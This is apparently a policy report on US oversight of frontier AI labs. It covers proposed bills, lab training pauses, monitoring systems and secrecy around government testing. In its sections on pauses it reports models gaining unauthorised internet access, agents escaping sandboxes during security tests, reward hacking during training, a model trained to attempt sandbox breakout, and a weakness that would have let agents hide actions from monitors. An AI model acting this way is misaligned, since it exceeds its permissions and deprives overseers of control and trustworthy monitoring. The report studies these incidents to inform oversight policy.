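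The draft became the FRONTIER Act, which the two representatives introduced on 23 July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The Commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary by Rep. Trahan's office (2026). The bill doesn't rely on a government test before each release. PolicyRisk calculates that a provisional order could last about 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewals. Breaking an emergency order could cost a lab up to $10 million a day.

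This would have improved on the Fable letter in some ways, since Lutnick would have needed a written finding and his order would have expired. It would also have made it harder for him to act. Anthropic described the jailbreak as a trick that finds a few known software flaws, which is nowhere near an imminent catastrophe. He would have had a better argument if Amazon was right that the jailbreak gave Fable the abilities of Mythos.

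The bill's future is uncertain. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would let states keep stricter laws, but she had not released the full text by 29 November, when Broadband Breakfast published *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might continue without him.

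The American AI Security Act would come closest to a licence. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a mandatory NSA review before a covered model's first release and after any substantial modification. The lab would hand over the model and information about its training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, a wider range of risks than the June order's hacking test covers. The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and the lab would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model.

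If the government missed its deadline, the lab could release the model. That rule would keep an understaffed agency from blocking a product indefinitely, but the public could get an unexamined model because the NSA was busy. The risk is highest when several labs launch at once. As a compromise, the lab could release the model only to a limited group of users at the deadline, until the review ended. Labs also update their models often, so the bill's effect would depend heavily on what counts as a "substantial" modification. If every new ability triggered another 60-day review, a lab might delay safety improvements to bundle them with other changes.

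In the Senate, John Thune, the majority leader, was negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. According to a Reuters report relayed in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the bill would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The negotiators had not agreed how much power to give the government or who would run the tests, and they had published no text by mid-September. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released her own principles on 7 October, which included a testing role for the federal government (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)).

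Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft bill on halting dangerous models. Under the terms described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could halt a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend it. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The possible harm would also have to exceed the thresholds in California's SB 53 of $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured.

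Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours in an emergency, so a court hearing need not be slow. Evidence is the harder problem, because Commerce would have to show a risk of great harm before the harm occurred, and the outside evaluators who might supply the proof would be new. The draft would probably have kept Fable 5 on sale in June, which is a reason to read it partly as Anthropic's response to that order. It also protects other labs from the same treatment, and all of them could learn what the law requires from a judge's written decision.

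Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require operators of very large AI systems to keep the ability to shut them down. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents, but it would not provide for testing models before release. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

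| Proposal | Who tests or audits | Who could stop a release | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Not CAISI | Company proposal |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private auditors | Commerce secretary, in an emergency | In the House; revision under way |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | NSA, through its recommendations | Before two House committees |
| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar talks | Disputed | Federal government, subject to court challenge | No text by mid-September |
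| Anthropic's draft | Registered private evaluators | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Private draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No testing before release | Homeland Security, after an incident | Before a House committee |

Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, which improves the prospects for mandatory rules. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that they will press for laws on frontier models but notes that divided government makes the outcome uncertain. Trump can veto a bill, and Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. A testing law therefore needs either his signature or many Republican votes.

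## Directing training and internal use

A rule about release doesn't prevent harm that a model causes during a test, as in the attack on Hugging Face. The model involved was unreleased, so a government review 30 days before launch would probably have come too late. To prevent such accidents, an oversight body has to influence how a lab trains its models and how the lab's staff use them.

### Harm before release

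*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes several dangers that arise inside a lab. A thief could steal the weights of a model that only staff use, or the staff could misuse it. A sufficiently capable model might copy its own weights to outside computers before its training is complete. Developers also can't reliably predict which abilities a larger model will have, so a training run they expected to be routine may become dangerous partway through.

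Tests don't always reveal a model's problems before staff start using it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. Anthropic has likewise admitted that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that behind its own security incidents. (A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions.) The first weeks of internal use are therefore partly a test, during which the lab's own systems are exposed to the model.

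The other concern is speed. A lab can use a new model to write code and design experiments for the next one, which may arrive sooner and speed up the one after it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that this process, known as recursive self-improvement, was starting across the industry and could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI. The evidence is mixed. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, notes that Anthropic's measurements showed faster improvement beginning with its Mythos models. Independent measurements by Epoch AI, a research group, showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

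IFP warns that a lab whose internal models are far ahead of the public ones could gain economic or hacking power that nobody outside can match. Blocking a model's release could increase this danger by widening the gap if officials still let the lab use the model in research.

### No known order to stop training

A news search on 4 December 2026 found no government order that made a lab stop a training run. The search was narrow and did not separately cover orders about internal use, so it can't rule out a secret or little-reported order. Finding none is unsurprising because existing legal powers cover training poorly.

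The nearest case is the June order over Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which restricted internal use by Anthropic's foreign employees but did not require the company to stop training.

The government seems to have played no part in OpenAI's decision to slow its work on Astra in August. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The best evidence about what a pause involves therefore comes from pauses that the labs chose themselves.

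### OpenAI's pauses

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped some of its inference (running a trained model to produce answers or actions). According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), this covered frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. The company soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then decided job by job what else could resume.

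OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, restarting it on 28 August after new safety and security requirements were in place. On 1 September, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that much of OpenAI's work continued during the pause, including smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products. OpenAI used the smaller runs to check its safeguards before attempting the large run. Many Astra jobs had to wait until staff moved them to more secure computers, starting with safety and alignment work.

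Before resuming, OpenAI wanted better isolation from the internet, wider monitoring and stronger evidence that its models behaved as intended. Under the new monitoring system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. Serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who are supposed to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the inference it watches, which gives a lab a continuing reason to monitor less.

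OpenAI's August post doesn't name the person who ordered the pause. Under the company's framework, the chief executive or someone he appoints would normally decide. Sam Altman publicly defended the slowdown, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outpaced safety and alignment (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

A second pause, covering both reinforcement learning and internal inference of frontier models, followed in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that OpenAI said it resumed both on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at about 20 September. However, AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government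 sites* (2026) placed the decision on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. The company may have stopped one run first and widened the pause later.

To prepare for a restart, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes (sealed computing environments) and reached the live internet. Staff fixed the flaws, tightened the network and improved the systems for monitoring models and shutting them down.

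On 28 September, during this pause, OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Halting a rollout doesn't in itself prevent staff from using the model or training a successor from it, and OpenAI resumed frontier training three days later.

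### Anthropic's pauses

Axios reported that in mid-August Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. By the end of the month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had disclosed a more limited slowdown. After its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, the company stopped external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped internal ones too.

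It also paused what it called higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a set of tasks, plus the software and scoring rules used to train a model on them. One training run can draw on many environments, so a lab can remove the risky ones and keep the rest. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments remained paused pending manual review, and others pending a better automated detector.

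Anthropic told Axios that the pauses gave it time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Outside testers had to accept new rules on isolation, monitoring and the limits of each test before their work restarted. Like OpenAI, Anthropic did not name the person who made the decision.

Two earlier interventions show how narrow a pause can be. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to reward hack, or earn rewards without properly doing its tasks. Staff restarted from a checkpoint saved before the behaviour appeared. In April they froze changes to the training environments for about a month but did not announce a halt to training. Their checks flagged more than 10% of the environments, and each flagged one needed new certification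 before it could return.

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that smaller research projects would continue and that Amodei might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on security. He said that no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October filing for its stock market listing, according to UA.News' *Anthropic halted AI model training for more than a month*.

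| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Length | What the lab required to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | Reinforcement learning on latest models for release; risky research inference | Smaller runs, other research, customer products | Two weeks; longer for the largest run and some Astra work | Isolation, monitoring, evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal inference of frontier models | Security tests using AI agents | 11 days, by OpenAI's count | Repairs, network limits, better monitoring and shutdown |
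| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training environments; cyber evaluations | Lower-risk environments | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | New detectors; manual review in some cases |
| Anthropic, November | Start of the next large pretraining run | Smaller research projects | At least six weeks | Progress on security and alignment that satisfies Anthropic |

### What an order to pause would have to settle

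The fictional order to Alder identified a run by its number and a saved checkpoint. That wouldn't work for OpenAI's largest planned run or Anthropic's next pretraining run, because a run that hasn't started has no checkpoint. Officials would have to describe it by its planned computing power, its purpose or the model it builds on. They could also define models by capability, as OpenAI's monitoring rules do by covering every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The order would then need to specify the tests for comparing two models.

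An order to stop a training run may also need to name the environments used in it. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that earlier models had cheated in or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree. If officials stop one run but leave its faulty environments in use, another model may learn the same habits in the next run. The order also has to cover inference separately if staff are to stop using the model.

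Safety work is the obvious exemption, and both labs allowed for it. But agents in OpenAI's security tests, which were meant to make its systems safe, reached the live internet. Anthropic's experiment required staff to deliberately create a more dangerous model, although it attacked only outside systems that another model simulated. Officials could exempt such work if it takes place on isolated computers and someone approves each experiment. If they exempted anything a lab labels "safety research", the lab would decide how much of its work the order covers.

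Outsiders had few ways to check that either lab had stopped. Anthropic disclosed its August pauses after most of the training had resumed. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had restarted on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety groups, said a review earlier in the year had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

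Anthropic's November delay is even harder to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. The stock market filing offers some reassurance, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk, but it doesn't show what the computers were doing. To check the delay, an official would need records showing which chips were assigned to each job, and preferably an embedded evaluator to question anything odd in them.

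Those records could also show whether a lab had moved the work elsewhere. Suppose Alder stops a run that used 20,000 chips. A week later, 8,000 of them are running safety tests, 2,000 are idle and 10,000 are running a new project under a different name. Officials should ask what the new project is and whether it uses the same data, environments or staff. Some work was bound to shift during the labs' own pauses because smaller projects continued. According to UA.News, Amodei acknowledged that smaller research would make up for part of the November delay.

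When a government orders a lab to pause work, it can track staff more easily than ideas. In spring 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its earlier work. An order could require a lab to report similar moves, but it couldn't easily stop a researcher from thinking through a suspended experiment and running it as soon as the pause ended.

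In all these cases the lab decided when to resume. People who understood the systems could decide quickly, but they were judging their own repairs. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid warnings about training environments as false alarms, so the flawed environments stayed in use. Under an order, an official outside the company should give permission to resume after an independent test. The official would also have to work quickly. If an AI regulator copied the FDA's 30-day period for answering a company, the wait for a reply alone could last almost three times as long as OpenAI's September pause.

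Permission to resume training should also specify which checkpoint the lab restarts from. If a model has already learned to evade its monitors, continuing from the latest checkpoint keeps that behaviour, even if the network is now secure. Anthropic's February decision to discard three days of training is a useful precedent, but the loss was small. A lab would resist much harder if a problem had gone undetected for two months and it had to discard that much training.

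### The employees' letter and Amodei's three steps

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the ability to slow down but did not say when it should be used. IFP agrees that some preparation is worthwhile but objects that the letter gives no specific justification for its claims and could cover many different policies. The signatories know more than most people about what happens inside labs, so their warning is worth taking seriously, but the letter doesn't specify what an official should order.

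Amodei's September essay is more specific. He proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult.
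3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

He says that under pacing, training and technical progress would continue, but labs would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. His main reason is that today's models are capable enough to be worth studying, so an extra year or two could produce research that a pause in 2023 could not have.

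In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The speed limits would directly restrict internal use. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, with exemptions for alignment, security and other safety work.

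Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models might separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, provided that labs didn't use the time to prepare everything else and then catch up.

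Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, raises a more fundamental objection. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Amodei also reasons from the rivalry with China, but concludes that a full pause would be wrong because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

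Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. OpenAI's 11-day pause equals 6% of that lead of about 182 days, and Anthropic's six-week delay equals 23%. Competition with China is therefore a weak argument against a short pause ordered after an accident, but a much stronger one against a domestic slowdown lasting a year or more, including the longer waiting periods that Amodei wants Congress to require.

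### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI has proposed requiring structured safety documents, ideally a full safety case, before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This requirement would put the burden of proof on the lab, much as the FDA does with drug companies. The documents would also give an outside reviewer specific claims to check, such as that the training network has no route to the internet.

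A safety case is only as reliable as the tests behind it. If OpenAI had written one for the long-task model it described in July, it would presumably have cited the evaluations that missed the new failures. Anthropic's audits could have supported an equally mistaken case. Requiring a safety case is still useful because it exposes assumptions that staff might otherwise leave unstated, but a lab should have to keep monitoring the run after approval.

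OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* calls on California to amend SB 53 to require labs to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. Requiring monitoring seems a more practical place to begin than requiring safety cases, because an inspector can check whether a monitor was running and how staff responded to its alerts, even while researchers disagree about what a convincing safety case would contain.

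### The Institute for Progress's plan

IFP would keep most AI development going and restrict only the automated research most likely to cause severe harm. The government would first identify the activities that pose that risk and set thresholds for them. If a lab crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving customers, developing new applications, or doing research that makes AI and society safer.

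IFP therefore wants the plan to avoid wasting a lab's resources during a pause, minimise delay to existing AI products, keep costs low in case the feared acceleration never happens, and avoid putting cautious labs at a disadvantage. Its immediate recommendations are mostly preparatory. They include a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, better information about automated research, and a consortium of government and industry to develop ways to verify how labs use their chips.

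However, the plan depends on thresholds that nobody has set. IFP asks how long policymakers would have to act if capabilities kept growing exponentially. A government could take two years to agree on a threshold that the labs pass in the first year. The incentive to reallocate work is also flawed, because research into making AI more reliable may also make it better at research. The plan is a sensible way to prepare for an order, but officials would need a provisional threshold in the meantime.

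### A board over a centralised project

Hastings-Woodhouse considers a more drastic arrangement, in which the US government takes direct control of the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. The paper is about how to make such a project safer if the government decides to pursue one, and is not an argument for doing so.

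Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal authority to approve or reject major decisions, especially training a new model or giving an existing one wider permissions. The project would need a safety case to pass each formal checkpoint. Both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Staff would report to leadership at regular intervals, after set increases in computing power, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability on a list. Staff could also use a separate channel to dissent and have someone represent them anonymously.

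This board would have the clearest formal power over training of any body discussed so far, but it would belong to a government that relied on the project's success for its security. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy shows how overseers can come to promote the technology they supervise, and in one ending of *AI 2027*, the fictional committee votes to continue because a rival is close behind. Expert members with fixed terms might resist these pressures better than politicians would. But if they failed, no independent lab or regulator could correct them, and the government would have concentrated the most powerful AI in a single organisation.

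### An international halt

The most restrictive proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, a likely cause of human extinction. Scher and colleagues, who work there, propose that the United States and China lead an agreement to stop its development until someone can build it safely, which could take decades. The agreement divides training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use:

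| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Prohibited |

The upper limit is one-hundredth of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in the American state laws. Some open models that anyone can already download exceeded it in training. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took roughly 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but labs could not train a new one on that scale.

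Member countries would enforce the limits by locating existing AI chips, tracking new ones and inspecting how their owners used them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The agreement would also ban some research into more efficient training methods, because they could produce a dangerous model within the computing limit.

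The proposal acknowledges large drawbacks. Countries would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its technological lead, inspections could leak secrets, and some governments might abuse their new powers. It argues that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. A reader who thinks the danger is that large, and that no milder policy would reduce it much, has good reason to accept those drawbacks. Someone who thinks safety research can keep up with slower frontier AI development would probably prefer Amodei's approach.

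Verification is the weakest part. The chip features that would show whether a computer is training a new model or running an existing one still need development, so inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips. IFP recommends building test sites and a first fully verifiable data centre, which suggests that little of this technology has been tried at full scale. Counting chips also can't reveal a new training method in a researcher's notebook. MIRI's team concedes that the political will for an agreement doesn't yet exist. In his November essay, Amodei praised American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but the two countries would need far more trust to inspect each other's data centres.

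## Directing what is disclosed and what is kept secret

An inspector who checks whether a lab has paused a training run may see methods that the lab hides from its rivals. Officials who test a model may learn things they want to hide from foreign intelligence services. An oversight body therefore has to decide who may share what with whom, and the law differs depending on who discloses the information and who receives it.

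### Who can require or forbid disclosure

| Direction | Who can require disclosure | Who can forbid it | Main interests against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab to government | State regulators, the European Commission, courts, congressional committees with subpoenas | Seldom anyone, though legal privilege protects some records | Trade secrets |
| Government to lab | Courts, mainly when officials take or restrict the lab's property | The president and agencies, by classifying information | National security |
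| Lab to public | California now, and New York from January 2027 | Officials, under export, patent or atomic energy law; the lab, through staff contracts | Trade secrets, national security, free speech |
| Government to public | Congress, and courts under the Freedom of Information Act | The president and agencies, by classifying information | National security, labs' trade secrets |

A lab that shares a secret with officials will worry that they may disclose it. The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to reveal a company's trade secrets without legal authority. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government could owe a company compensation for disclosing pesticide data it had promised to keep confidential, but not for data the company submitted after the law gave notice of possible disclosure. A statute on AI testing should therefore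 specify in advance which parts of a lab's report officials may publish.

Labs have weaker rights to learn what the government knows. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington held that officials who ordered a company to give up wind farms near a Navy site had to show the company their unclassified evidence and let it reply. A lab could use that case against an order that restricted its property, but would have trouble using it to find out why a voluntary test had gone badly.

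President Obama's 2009 order on classified information lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. So if staff at Alder discover that their model can break into a power company's network, officials can't make that discovery secret just by classifying it. But they can classify the NSA's own test of the same model, and any Alder employee who learns the result under a secrecy agreement must keep it secret.

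The First Amendment limits how officials can control a lab's public statements. Courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which ban publication in advance. They more readily accept requirements to publish plain facts, but in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) an appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined contested categories such as hate speech. A requirement to publish a test score would probably survive a legal challenge more easily than a requirement to publish an opinion about catastrophic risk. The White House has also made a free speech argument, claiming that overseeing all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation," as quoted in PBS's *Trump signs executive order*.

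The White House Accord doesn't require companies to publish what their auditors find. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the companies' promise in the accord to develop AI in a way that builds trust with the public. Building that trust will be difficult if the public never sees an audit.

### The halt to CAISI's publications

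Until mid-2026 CAISI published some of its findings. In September 2025, for example, it reported that agents built on the most secure model from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. A company choosing a model could use that result, and outside scientists could criticise the method.

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had already run more than 40 evaluations, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, and labs gave its testers versions with weaker safeguards. White House officials then told CAISI to remove an announcement about working with those three companies, according to unnamed people cited in a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins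 In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

The same people said that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the new executive order on frontier models. The order required a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the White House text lets agencies share the assessments with developers "as appropriate."

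Security was probably a real motive, but rivalry between officials may have been another. Some in the administration saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over testing, and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

The agencies finished the framework by 1 August, so officials could no longer defend the halt as a short pause while they designed the new system. But the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, still wasn't publishing its research in November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Congress had been asking why since August. Two former officials also described a recent request that the centre's staff report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others think the connection could bring the centre more prominence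 and money.

### The fight over the August framework

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, asked for the August framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026) argued in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch was choosing which products companies could release, and to which customers, without oversight from Congress or the public. Protect Democracy wanted an injunction covering only unclassified records, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

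On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which ran to 60 pages. It did so despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes what the government's index contains:

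- a seven-page framework dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of the executive order dated 24 May, which the government cited as its record on legal authority;
- 28 messages to labs, 46 pages in total, identifying the "trusted partners" who could use a covered model before its release.

The earliest message dates from 25 June, five weeks before the agencies finished the framework, so officials were already approving partners without it. The government withheld the partners' names partly because they came from labs' confidential customer lists. That is a fair reason to withhold a company's name, since a lab's rivals would like to know its best customers, but a poor reason to hide how many partners officials approved or which industries they came from.

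To withhold the framework itself, the government relied partly on an exemption that covers only properly classified records. But the official who defended the secrecy to Axios in August had implied that the text was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or only some passages may be classified. If only some are, the law would normally require officials to release the rest, but they told Protect Democracy that they could not separate out any part for release. That claim is hard to accept for any passages on procedure.

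A judge can overrule the agency's refusal to disclose. Courts consider such refusals afresh, and the agency has to justify them, as the US District Court for the District of Colorado explained in an unrelated case. In practice, judges often defer to officials on whether disclosure would harm national security. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on this refusal by early November.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

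The government has good reasons to keep parts of its testing secret. A hacking test may include software flaws that nobody has fixed, and publishing the test would reveal those flaws to criminals. Test tasks that reach the internet can also end up in training data, and a model may then score well from memory. A foreign intelligence service can use a detailed report on what a model can attack to decide which model's weights to steal.

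Officials can apply the security argument very broadly. In 2026 the Pentagon's weapons-testing office removed its public reports from its website, although the law requires it to publish its annual reports online. A defence official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine such reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Combining harmless facts may reveal a secret, but that reasoning could justify withholding almost any report.

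The main drawback for a lab is that it can't check the threshold officials apply to it. Suppose the NSA tells Alder that its new model is a covered frontier model. Alder can't repeat the test to find out whether the testers made a mistake, such as giving the model a tool customers won't have. It also can't tell whether a small change would bring the model below the threshold. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported a fear among smaller and open-source labs that such frameworks could entrench closed models with government approval.

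Officials can sometimes share useful information without revealing the secrets behind it. In 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear technology from innocent ones. Anthropic used the list to build a filter without needing the weapon designs. The NSA could likewise describe the kinds of task in its test and the tools, time and number of attempts it allows, and publish old tasks once they are no longer dangerous. An outsider with a security clearance could check any result that a lab disputes.

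The public knows even less, because neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or reveal whether one took place, CBS News noted. The best-known account of the Astra review comes from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said in September that the company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive." Outsiders can't tell whether officials found nothing wrong, found a fault that OpenAI repaired, or missed one. By contrast, American regulators publish car crash test results, so drivers and journalists can compare them with what happens on the road.

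According to Semafor, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework. The signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) include Public Citizen, a consumer group that favours strong regulation, and the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. A columnist in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* was less concerned about the secrecy. He agreed that secret testing doesn't inspire confidence, but thought the reviews were mainly meant to warn the government early about new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway.

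### The NSA and the cryptographers

American officials have tried to control private research before. Until the 1970s the NSA did most of the country's advanced work on cryptography, the science of secret codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, then at Stanford University, published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key. Academics were now working on problems that the NSA considered its own.

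In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote in a private capacity to an engineers' association he belonged to, warning that discussing cryptography research at international conferences could break the arms export rules. Stanford's lawyers thought Hellman's students would be more vulnerable than he was if the government prosecuted, so he presented their joint papers himself at a conference that October. The government did not prosecute him. In 1978 the Justice Department's lawyers advised that using the export rules to restrain private scientists from publishing ideas about cryptography was unconstitutional.

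The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then looked for a voluntary arrangement. A study group set up by the American Council on Education, which represents universities, proposed one in 1981. Researchers could send their papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could ask for changes. Researchers could refuse, and an advisory committee could consider disagreements. George Davida, a computer scientist in the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary restraints would damage research.

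The NSA's review did little visible harm, because the agency asked for few changes, but it didn't keep much cryptography secret. Public-key methods spread around the world and now protect online payments. In 1989 the NSA objected to an encryption paper by Ralph Merkle, a researcher at Xerox. The company, a government contractor, agreed not to publish it, but a reviewer passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

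A similar review could help with AI papers. An NSA expert might notice that one paragraph in a safety paper describes a usable attack, and the author could remove it without losing the main result. Review would work less well for training methods. Cryptographers wanted to publish, but leading labs already keep many of their best methods from competitors, so the agency would see few of the most important papers. Review would apply to model weights only when a lab planned to release them for download, and even then an expert couldn't make the weights safe by removing one part.

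### Patent secrecy orders

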